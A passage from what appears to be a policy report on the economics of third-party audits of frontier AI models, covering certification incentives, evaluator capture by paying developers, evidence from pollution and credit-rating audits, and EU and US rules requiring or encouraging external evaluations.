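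These values, also invented, show how wide the trap can be: *t* = 10, *v* = 20, ℓ = 1, *c* = 2, λ₀ = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 and *k* = 0.1. A developer that improved alone would certify until 39% of users understood the difference. Its profit before subtracting the cost of the investment would rise only from 5 to about 6, so *F*<sub>H</sub> is 1.0. The other limits are *F*<sub>L</sub> = 1.5 and *F*<sub>W</sub> = 9.1.

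| Fixed investment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both developers choose high quality |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | Both choose high or both choose low, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 1.5 to 9.1 | Both choose low quality, although one better model would be worth its cost |
| Above 9.1 | Both choose low quality, and a single better model would not be worth its cost |

The trap is wide because everyone who uses the better model benefits from its reliability, but only 39% of users are willing to pay for it. If half of users understood the difference without any certification, the trap would start at 3.6 instead of 1.5. Legal liability would help even if no more users understood the difference. If the less reliable model cost its developer 3 more per user in claims, the trap would start at 2.4.

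Zhang and colleagues assume that users draw no conclusions from a developer's silence, so unraveling cannot occur in their model. They also assume that every user buys from one of the two developers, so a poor AI system never drives users out of the market. Both assumptions make the trap more likely. Their analysis also implies that neither developer buys certification when both systems are good, because a certificate would no longer set either apart. An analyst who saw no certificates could not tell from that alone whether both systems were reliable or neither was.

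### When the audience reads a certificate imperfectly

Customers who misread certificates can lead more developers to buy them, the opposite of what happens when customers ignore them. In the earlier example, with developers spread evenly from 0 to 100, suppose the certificate is so vague that customers learn almost nothing from it except that the developer bought one. If every developer above *t* buys a certificate, customers pay certified developers about (100 + *t*)/2 and uncertified ones *t*/2. The difference is about 50 for any *t*, so if a certificate costs 10, every developer buys one. Customers then pay all of them roughly 50, as they would without certificates, and each developer is 10 worse off.

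Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, analyse the cases between a perfectly clear certificate and a nearly useless one. A company knows its own value, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It can pay to disclose this value, but investors see it with a random error. An average company that only just chooses to disclose benefits from this error, because investors can't distinguish it from better ones.

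If the cost of disclosure is below a certain limit, every company discloses. This happens, for example, when the cost and the typical error both equal σ. The limit rises with the error, towards about 1.6σ. Above the limit there are two equilibria. In one, relatively few companies disclose, and a higher cost reduces their number. In the other, most companies disclose and silence is very damaging. There, a higher cost must be matched by a larger penalty for silence, which is possible only if the silent group shrinks to the very worst companies, so more companies disclose as disclosure gets more expensive.

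Bertomeu and colleagues then let a certifier set the fee. When the typical error is more than about 0.37σ, most companies buy the certificate at a high fee, even in the equilibrium that is cheapest for them. The certifier's profit in that equilibrium rises with the error, so an evaluator in this position would have a financial reason to keep its reports vague, whether or not the developer that chose it also pressed it to be lenient.

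These results hold only if customers and investors notice which companies have no certificate and pay those companies less. If most customers never ask about certificates, a vague certificate sells no better than an unreadable one. The extreme version also requires that a company's value could be arbitrarily low. If quality has both a lower and an upper limit, as in our example, no company is willing to get certified when the fee is high enough.

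### What buyers did in two experiments

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use information about AI quality. In the experiment, 330 people recruited online each made 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, from a set that changed each time. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Each correct answer earned £0.10.

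Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw no information about quality, while others saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the poor ones, just as a model can do well on a benchmark and fail in real use. A final group faced nine poor systems but also saw the quality of each system's data, which identified the one good system with certainty.

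The chances in this table follow from the numbers of good and poor systems.

| Poor systems out of ten | Information shown | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that one with the best label is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |
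| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 23% | 90% | 3.0 |

The accuracy label helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. With nine poor systems, even a system with the best label was right only 34% of the time, and the researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time. The best response was therefore to stop delegating, but many participants continued. Those with full information delegated too little, handing over only 57.7% of decisions although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time.

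Real customers may be similarly slow to act on a certificate, and a developer would then earn less trust revenue than the information is worth. The experiment can't show whether good sellers would disclose and bad ones would stay silent, because the researchers chose which labels appeared.

In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) put 152 students in Vietnam into groups of two sellers and two buyers, reshuffled every round. Each seller's product had a random quality that buyers could not see. In some sessions, sellers could choose whether to buy a certificate, at a price between 10 and 25, and then whether to show the result. An accurate certificate always gave the true quality, while a noisy one gave it with a probability of 50–90% and otherwise gave a random number from the range of possible qualities.

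| Range of quality | Certificates available | Sellers that bought one | Average price asked | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | None | – | 71 | 49 | 9 |
| 50–100 | Accurate | 55% | 64 | 43 | 17 |
| 50–100 | Noisy | 45% | 75 | 45 | 4 |
| 80–100 | None | – | 56 | 49 | 39 |
| 80–100 | Accurate | 56% | 60 | 46 | 36 |
| 80–100 | Noisy | 27% | 79 | 64 | 15 |

Buyers partly behaved as Grossman and Milgrom predict. In the wide range of quality, they bought 79% of the time when certificates did not exist, but only 69% when accurate certificates existed and neither seller showed one. In the narrow range, where the worst product was still worth 80, they kept buying even when neither seller showed a certificate. A developer may therefore lose little by not showing a certificate if customers believe that every frontier model is basically sound.

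The sellers' behaviour was much further from full unravelling. Nearly half did not buy an accurate certificate. In the wide range, their average quality was 70, compared with 78 for those that did, so going without a certificate indicated lower quality on average, but not necessarily the lowest.

Noisy certificates brought sellers higher profits than accurate ones, and buyers did worse. Shapiro and Vu explain that random errors make two similar products look different, so the seller with the luckier result can charge more. In their theory, this effect outweighs the loss of information only if buyers particularly dislike getting less than they expected. The difference in sellers' profits was large and statistically significant only in the narrow range, where the accurate group had 12 participants and the noisy group had 20. If noisy certificates do raise profits, developers with closely matched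 models might prefer a vague industry-wide certificate to a precise one.

Sellers in the experiment bought fewer noisy certificates than accurate ones. In the wide range, 32% of sellers bought a noisy certificate when it was right half the time, and 52% did when it was right 90% of the time. The noisy-disclosure model has the opposite pattern in its high-fee equilibrium, where vague certificates are widely adopted. The experiment doesn't test that model directly, because it had two competing sellers and the researchers set the fees. For now, it is a reason to expect vague certificates to reduce demand for audits, unless clear evidence shows that customers penalize developers for disclosing nothing.

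### When developers can hide bad results

A developer may be able to commission an audit privately and publish it only if the result is good. Suppose there are 100 developers, and each one's model is equally likely to be safe (worth 100 to customers) or unsafe (worth 0). Developers can learn whether their model is safe only from an audit. Leaving aside any effect on the price, 50 developers gain from an audit because their engineers learn something useful from it, 10 would lose 30 each, and the other 40 would lose 60 each.

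If the law requires developers to publish every result, an audited model sells for either 100 or 0, which averages 50. An unaudited model also sells for 50, because the lack of a published result means only that nobody has examined it. Audits therefore don't raise the average price, and only the first 50 developers buy an audit. The public sees about 25 good results and 25 bad ones.

If developers can hide bad results, 60 buy an audit. About 30 publish a good result and the other 30 say nothing. Those 30 and the 40 that buy no audit form a silent group of 70, of which 20 have safe models, so well-informed customers pay each developer in the group about 29. An audit gives a developer an even chance of getting 100 instead of 29, which is worth about 36 on average. That covers the loss for the 10 developers that would otherwise lose 30 by buying an audit, but not for the 40 that would lose 60.

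| | Audits bought | Good results published | Bad results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Developers may hide results | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Audit demand is 20% higher when developers can hide results, but the public sees 40% fewer results and can't tell a model that failed from one that nobody tested. A funder who counted only audits would think it was better to let developers hide results.

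Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this trade-off for product safety. Compulsory disclosure is better for consumers for a given amount of information that companies have. But companies gather more information when they may keep quiet about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. They also find that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful.

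The public can learn as much or more when developers have more privacy. If none of the 100 developers gained from an audit in itself, none would buy one if they had to publish it. In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the audience is never worse off, and is sometimes better off, when it can't see what evidence a seller is gathering, because the seller then can't resist looking for good news in secret. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes an earlier result by Henry (2009) in which a seller does extra research to reassure an audience that suspects it of selective reporting.

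Developers that admit evaluators to their offices must decide how much of the assessment to make public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several levels of publicity. Complete secrecy may make developers more willing to host an assessment, but outsiders then cannot judge its scope or quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems found. If outsiders are told only that an assessment took place, they still don't know what it found. Under another option, the evaluator controls the report and the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. The public then learns much more, so developers that expect bad findings have more reason to refuse an assessment.

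A compromise is to publish the scope and date of every audit when it begins, even if the findings stay private. In the example, customers could then identify the 30 developers that failed, because they would see that an audit had begun but no good result had followed. Developers would gain nothing by hiding bad results, and demand would fall back to 50 audits. Missing results are also ambiguous in system cards, where they could mean a failed test or no test.

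### Who reads audit reports and what they do about it

Nobody seems to have measured how many customers, insurers or investors read audits of frontier models, or how much more they pay because of the audits, so an analyst forecasting audit demand will have to find out. Cihon and colleagues note that a certification programme may have to advertise its value before customers know to penalise companies that fail.

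The analyst should weight readers by how much they spend. If one customer in ten reads the reports and those customers provide half of a developer's revenue, the threshold in the readable-certificate example is 40. If one in ten still read the reports but all customers spent the same, no developer would certify. A few banks and government departments with specialist staff could therefore support more auditing than millions of individual subscribers.

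The developer's choice also depends on whether readers of the certificate can tell a deep audit from a light one. In the earlier example of a release with a hidden flaw, the developer preferred the deep audit only if it brought in over $16 million more trust revenue than the light one. Suppose the deep audit would bring in $30 million more if every customer understood the difference. If only customers who account for half of that extra revenue understood it, the deep audit would bring in just $15 million more, and the developer would buy the light one.

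Evidence on these questions could come from contracts that require an audit report, price differences between otherwise similar suppliers, insurance premiums that depend on an audit, and investment terms that mention one. Surveys that ask whether customers value safety are weaker evidence and will not settle the questions, since people can value a certificate without paying for it. It would also help to know whether any customer has left or demanded a discount because a developer had no report. If a developer has never lost a sale by not disclosing a report, the unravelling argument gives it no reason to disclose.

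Insurers and investors can read a report on behalf of many other people. But like the shareholders in the monitoring explanation, they have little reason to pay for evidence about harm to outsiders if the harm would never cost them money.

More competition between developers may not leave customers and investors better informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding another informed party does not always reveal more, and the audience can be worse off when disclosure becomes cheaper. A subsidy that persuades one developer to publish could therefore lead another to publish less, so a funder should track reports from the whole industry, not only those it paid for.

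## How evaluators behave when the developer chooses and pays them

The certificates discussed so far were truthful, or wrong only by accident. But an evaluator can find a serious flaw and play it down in its report. In a developer-pays arrangement, the developer selects and pays the evaluator. This gives the evaluator a reason to play down flaws, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. An evaluator that loses its independence because it relies on the developer it judges has been captured.

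### When leniency pays

In an invented example, an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a client's model. The client is worth $15 million in profit over the next three years and will leave if the evaluator reports the flaw in full. If the evaluator softens the finding, it keeps the client but runs a 10% risk that the public later finds out.

Leniency gains the evaluator $15 million but carries a 10% chance of exposure, so honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $150 million. In general, honesty is more profitable if exposure would cost more than *qV*/*e*, where *V* is the value of the client, *q* is the chance that an honest report drives the client away, and *e* is the chance of exposure.

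| Chance that an honest report loses the client | Chance that leniency is exposed | Exposure must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | $150 million |
| 40% | 10% | $60 million |
| 100% | 30% | $50 million |
| 100% | 2% | $750 million |

A fine cannot take more than an evaluator is worth, and few evaluators are worth $150 million. Raising the fine beyond an evaluator's worth has no effect, but raising the chance of exposure still does. A vigilant payment, which the government takes back after a missed violation, would also give the evaluator more to lose.

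The evaluator's staff may never consciously make this calculation. Whether a flaw is "moderate" or "severe" is often a matter of judgement, and Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards the client can be unconscious. The developer still learns about the flaw and may repair it, but customers and regulators who read the softened report won't know to insist on a repair.

### A field experiment with pollution auditors

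The best evidence that these incentives change auditors' reports comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Under the usual system, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were apparently reporting many readings they had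 never taken.

About half of the experiment's 473 plants, chosen at random, moved to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

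The colleges also re-checked some plants under the usual system, to measure false reporting under both systems. Auditors under the usual system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
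| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Firms that worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

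Higher fees alone probably don't explain the change either. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, but the reform raised average pay by only 21,000. Without the re-checks, many auditors could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Plants under the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. This is a substantial reduction, since a standard deviation for one common measure of water pollution was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very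 dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. According to the regulator's own records, when its inspectors found pollution just above the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time, but it did so over 70% of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit. This suggests that accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, if a law made AI evaluators more independent but attached no consequences to their findings, their reports might improve without the models becoming any safer.

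Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the timing was not randomised. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment.

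The Gujarat reform would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A second laboratory can check a pollution reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. The experiment also had 42 audit firms available in its first year, and far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, although about 30% of plants still submitted none in a given year. In a voluntary system, a developer could refuse its assigned evaluator.

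### Shopping for a favourable rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other issuers bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. An issuer could often see the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) analyses this arrangement.

In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency's analysis is correct with probability *a*. The issuer pays the fee only if it publishes the rating, and no issuer pays to publish a bad rating. Suppose the agency's analysis indicates a bad investment but the agency calls it good. The investment really is bad with probability *a*, and it then defaults with probability *p*, which exposes the agency. If exposure costs the agency a reputation worth *R*, it inflates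 the rating when

fee > *a* × *p* × *R*

If *a* = 90% and *p* = 50%, the chance of exposure is 45%, so an agency with a reputation worth $20 million stays honest only if the fee is below $9 million. The leniency calculation is the same, except that it uses three years of business instead of a single fee.

The fee a credit rating agency can charge depends on how many investors take its ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, when more investors trust ratings and defaults are rarer. Similarly, AI evaluators might be most tempted to be lenient during a long period without visible accidents.

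In the model, a market with two rating agencies is less efficient than a monopoly under a wide range of assumptions, because the second agency gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. Shopping for ratings can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI system has a flaw that each evaluator independently finds 60% of the time. The next table shows how often the public sees only clean reports.

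| Evaluators hired | Developer publishes only the most favourable report | Developer must publish every report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |

Three audits make the published evidence much better or much worse than one audit would, depending on the disclosure rule. A customer who sees one clean report should ask how many evaluators the developer hired.

Bolton and colleagues find that charging issuers upfront, whatever the rating, would remove the agency's reason to inflate it, but that only compulsory disclosure of every rating would stop issuers from shopping for the best one. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may invest less in accuracy, so someone may need to oversee its methods. Upfront payment would also do little in the leniency example, where the evaluator worries about next year's contract.

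In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) looked for signs of shopping in data on 30,499 tranches, the slices of a loan pool that investors buy. If issuers had shopped for the most generous agency and published only its rating, tranches with a single rating should have done worse. After adjusting for a tranche's type and date, those with only one rater were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and the difference was 13.8 points among tranches that started with the top rating of AAA. Without that adjustment, tranches with more raters did worse, possibly because complicated securities needed more raters and were also easier to misjudge. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of tranches with one rater, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

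Shopping for a single lenient rater can explain only part of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three raters. An issuer could still have pressed two agencies to be lenient by threatening to drop one of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame the agencies' statistical models, which underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. AI evaluators that relied on the same flawed tests could also make the same mistakes, and changing who pays them would not fix that.

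### A simulation of an evaluator that sells advantages

Dave and colleagues include a small case study of capture in their simulated AI market. Six developers compete over 40 rounds, and the evaluator becomes a company that sells them advantages. A developer can pay to submit several versions of its model to a benchmark and count only the best score. Developers that pay also get early information about how new benchmarks will weigh different skills.

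The main finding is that two versions of the simulation gave opposite results. Selling advantages made the market more concentrated in 30 runs where the developers followed fixed rules (+0.041 on an index that equals 1 when one company has the whole market), but less concentrated in two runs where language models made the decisions (−0.029). The rule-based result could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.20), and two runs are far too few to establish the opposite effect.

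Both language-model runs also showed a slightly larger gap between developers' scores and how well their models served users. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller fraction of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses. It provides little evidence about lenient audits, because the evaluator sold extra attempts and early information but never softened a finding.

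Extra attempts also give developers an advantage outside the simulation. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking, before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimated that testing 20 versions would raise the expected best score by about 50 points. As with audit shopping, the published score can be misleading even if every score is honest.

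### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay: insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies, or a mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well each works. They do not estimate what each would cost, so the figures below combine other sources with the examples used earlier.

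**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. Even $10 million is more than METR spent in 2024. This would be a small expense for the developers. Control of the fund is the harder problem, because contributors who could influence its choices could steer work towards lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want an independent nonprofit to run it, which would also help with antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. If the fund were voluntary, a developer could refuse to pay and still benefit when other developers' audits increased public trust in the whole industry.

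The fund must choose the evaluators as well as pay them. Duflo and colleagues point out that if plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have shopped for favourable ones even with payment from a central pool.

An evaluator assigned to a developer has less to gain from pleasing it if the developer cannot rehire it. But each new evaluator must learn the developer's systems and is another organisation that could leak its secrets. If learning the systems cost $600,000 (an invented figure), changing evaluators every year would add $600,000 a year, while changing every three years would add $200,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where such costs are high.

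Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period. Rotation alone is probably weak, because false reports were common under Gujarat's usual system even though it had a three-year limit. Assigning evaluators to developers also doesn't stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, but these could make it even harder for evaluators to recruit from AI companies.

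**Limits on revenue from one client.** Suppose an evaluator that is lenient to keep one client has a 10% chance of being exposed, and would lose all its other clients if it were. It gains nothing on average from leniency if the other clients together bring in at least ten times as much revenue as that one. For this to hold for every client, none could provide more than one-eleventh of the evaluator's income, or about 9%. There are fewer than ten leading developers, so an evaluator could not meet this limit by working for them alone. For an evaluator with METR's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, the limit would be about $1.2 million per client. That might pay for an AAL-2 audit but not for an AAL-3 audit, which costs several million dollars a year. Strict limits could therefore push small evaluators to merge or take on unrelated work. The limits would also fail if every client expected leniency,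 because an honest evaluator would lose all of them.

Philanthropic donations already support much of the field, and evaluators funded this way don't depend on fees from developers. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of assessments. An AAL-3 audit takes several years, so it could end halfway through if a donor lost interest. Donors also end up paying to check risks that developers create.

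### Competition between licensed evaluators

Some proposals would let developers choose their evaluators and rely on the government to keep the evaluators honest. Licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would certify developers. Developers that volunteered for certification would get some protection from legal liability. These plans resemble Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market, and their supporters include the nonprofit Fathom.

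In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that IVOs would compete on speed and price and apply the weakest rules the government allowed. Rating agencies had government recognition too, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately. The penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also expects some AI customers to prefer lightly checked products, because others would bear part of the harm.

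Defenders reply, according to Scholl, that an IVO could lose its licence if its clients failed the government's standards. Reputation should also discipline evaluators, as when clients left Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. In the leniency example, these threats would work if the licence and reputation were together worth more than $150 million and the evaluator expected to lose them soon after exposure. If the loss came ten years later and the evaluator discounted future money by 10% a year, they would have to be worth about $390 million. The government must also be willing to revoke a licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain, and frontier AI also has few evaluators.

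The evidence on reputation is mixed. Duflo and colleagues mention some signs that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, but false reporting was still widespread. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) finds that competition pushes a more accurate auditor to behave more like a less accurate one. In the paper's model, fining auditors for what they miss doesn't help much, because companies must buy audits and auditors add the fines to their prices. Penalizing companies that make false statements works better. Fining auditors for deliberately hiding a finding might be more effective than fining them for missing one, since an honest auditor would never have to pay.

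Xu and colleagues also describe a case where clients paid for safety testing but did not obviously capture the tester. Underwriters Laboratory, which tests the safety of electrical goods, depended on insurance companies for its first decades. In 1935 it became a nonprofit and began charging manufacturers, but they never gained much power over it, perhaps because it was close to a monopoly and they had few alternatives. Developers would find a single dominant AI evaluator similarly hard to threaten, though it would have less reason to improve its tests or keep its prices down.

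Random assignment would stop developers from shopping among IVOs, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition meant to improve safety testing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors can still compete on accuracy. Plants could not choose their auditors, yet the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. A regulator could give more AI audits to evaluators whose earlier findings proved accurate, if it could find a fair way to check those findings.

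### Dependence without fees

An evaluator that accepts no money from developers can still fear losing access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that, because developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger future access. Access can also bring in money indirectly if donors support an evaluator because it can examine models that others cannot.

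Even an evaluator that cares only about safety may soften a report to keep its access to future releases. Suppose a blunt report would prevent $30 million more harm than a mild one, but the developer would respond by shutting the evaluator out of its next three releases. If the evaluator would prevent $20 million of harm at each release, writing the blunt report would prevent an extra $30 million of harm now but lose the chance to prevent $60 million later. The evaluator therefore writes the mild report, and readers cannot tell that it was softened.

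A contract could change this by guaranteeing the evaluator access to later releases whatever it reports. A guarantee covering two of the next three releases would be enough, because the evaluator would then lose only $20 million by reporting bluntly. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries reduce such pressure with compulsory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight. Compulsory audits would not be enough if the developer could still replace the evaluator.

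The evaluator should also consider who would replace it. If an equally capable and honest organisation would examine the next three releases, the public loses nothing when the first evaluator loses access, so the blunt report is clearly better. But the evaluator would still lose access and perhaps some funding, which gives its managers an incentive to believe that nobody else could do the work as well.

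## How laws, liability and insurance change the amount bought

A developer that can refuse audits can also punish an evaluator for a blunt report. Several laws and bills would therefore require audits or discourage developers from refusing them. They use four kinds of rule: a duty to buy audits, a duty with exceptions, a legal benefit for developers that opt in, and compulsory insurance.

### Four rules applied to one release

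In the earlier example of a release with a hidden flaw, the developer gained $3 million from the light audit and lost $13 million from the deep audit. A rule must therefore raise the developer's payoff from the deep audit, relative to the light one, by more than $16 million before the developer will buy the deep audit.

If the law requires the deep audit, the developer buys it when the expected fine for skipping it is above $16 million, such as a 10% chance of a fine above $160 million. If the law requires only "an audit", the developer buys the light one, as it would have without the law.

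Claiming an exception can be cheaper for the developer than buying a deep audit. Suppose the claim costs $1 million, and the regulator fines the developer $50 million if it rejects the claim. The developer will then prefer the claim as long as the regulator rejects fewer than 30% of such claims. At 30%, the claim's expected cost is $16 million (1 + 0.3 × 50), the same as the deep audit's.

A legal benefit might be a shield against lawsuits for developers that pass an audit. The shield is worth more to a developer when the audit is weaker, because a flaw is more likely to remain. Suppose the $200 million that a flaw would cost the developer is all legal claims, and the shield removes them. A deep audit leaves a 4% chance of a flaw, so the shield is worth only $8 million on average, half of what is needed. If a light audit also qualified, the remaining chance would be 7% and the shield would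 be worth $14 million.

Shields work better where liability is already heavy. If a flaw would cost the developer *D* million dollars, it expects to lose 0.07*D* + 3 million dollars with a light audit and no shield, or 25 million with a deep audit and a complete shield. It therefore chooses the deep audit when a flaw would cost more than $314 million, compared with $733 million without a shield.

Compulsory insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a premium that the developer pays now. If the premium equals the expected loss, it is lower after a deep audit than after a light one, by 3% of the insured amount. The deep audit costs $22 million more, so the developer buys it only if the insured losses are above $733 million, the same threshold as for liability. But insurance can also influence developers that liability would not, such as one that could never pay the claims or one that underestimates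 its risk. The developer that wrongly believed it had a 4% chance of a flaw bought no audit. If an insurer covered the $200 million and knew the chance was 10%, it would take $6 million off the premium for a light audit that costs $3 million.

| Rule | What changes for the developer | When it buys the deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | It risks a fine if it skips the audit | The expected fine is above $16 million |
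| Duty with exceptions | It can pay to claim an exception | A claim costs more than $16 million on average |
| Legal benefit | It escapes claims for flaws the audit missed | A flaw would otherwise cost it more than $314 million |
| Compulsory insurance | Its premium depends on the audit | The insured losses are above $733 million |

### The European duty and its exceptions

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta declined when it was published. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

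Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki).

The exception for similar models saves money on minor updates, where another full evaluation might find little, but it is harder to justify for a model much more capable than its predecessors. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator may matter more, because evaluators have few staff and a developer can offer unattractive terms. An evaluator might turn down a contract that allowed four days of testing and no publication, and the developer could then report that it had found nobody. The Commission could counter this by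 asking what terms the developer had offered.

The Code also leaves the depth of the evaluation open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code requires "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model queries and read its answers. At the middle level they also see some of its internal workings and substantial information about it, and at the highest they can examine and retrain the whole model. Charnock and colleagues think each level matches one of the standards the Code mentions, from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods. A developer that wanted to spend little could argue for the lowest level.

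The time evaluators get is equally flexible. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code could therefore increase the number of external evaluations without increasing evaluator effort as much.

### State laws and the proposed federal duty

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far third parties took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar transparency rules. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by supporters of independent verification, groups these two laws with one in Illinois and complains that they leave developers "grading their own homework".

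This kind of disclosure can still raise demand for audits if customers read the reports, because they can now distinguish a developer that reports no outside testing from one that never mentioned the subject.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make audits compulsory. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

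The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it has two tiers. Very large developers would have to meet the requirements in both columns.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
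| Who examines it | A competent third party with no financial interest in it | A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| Reports | Yearly | At least every six months |

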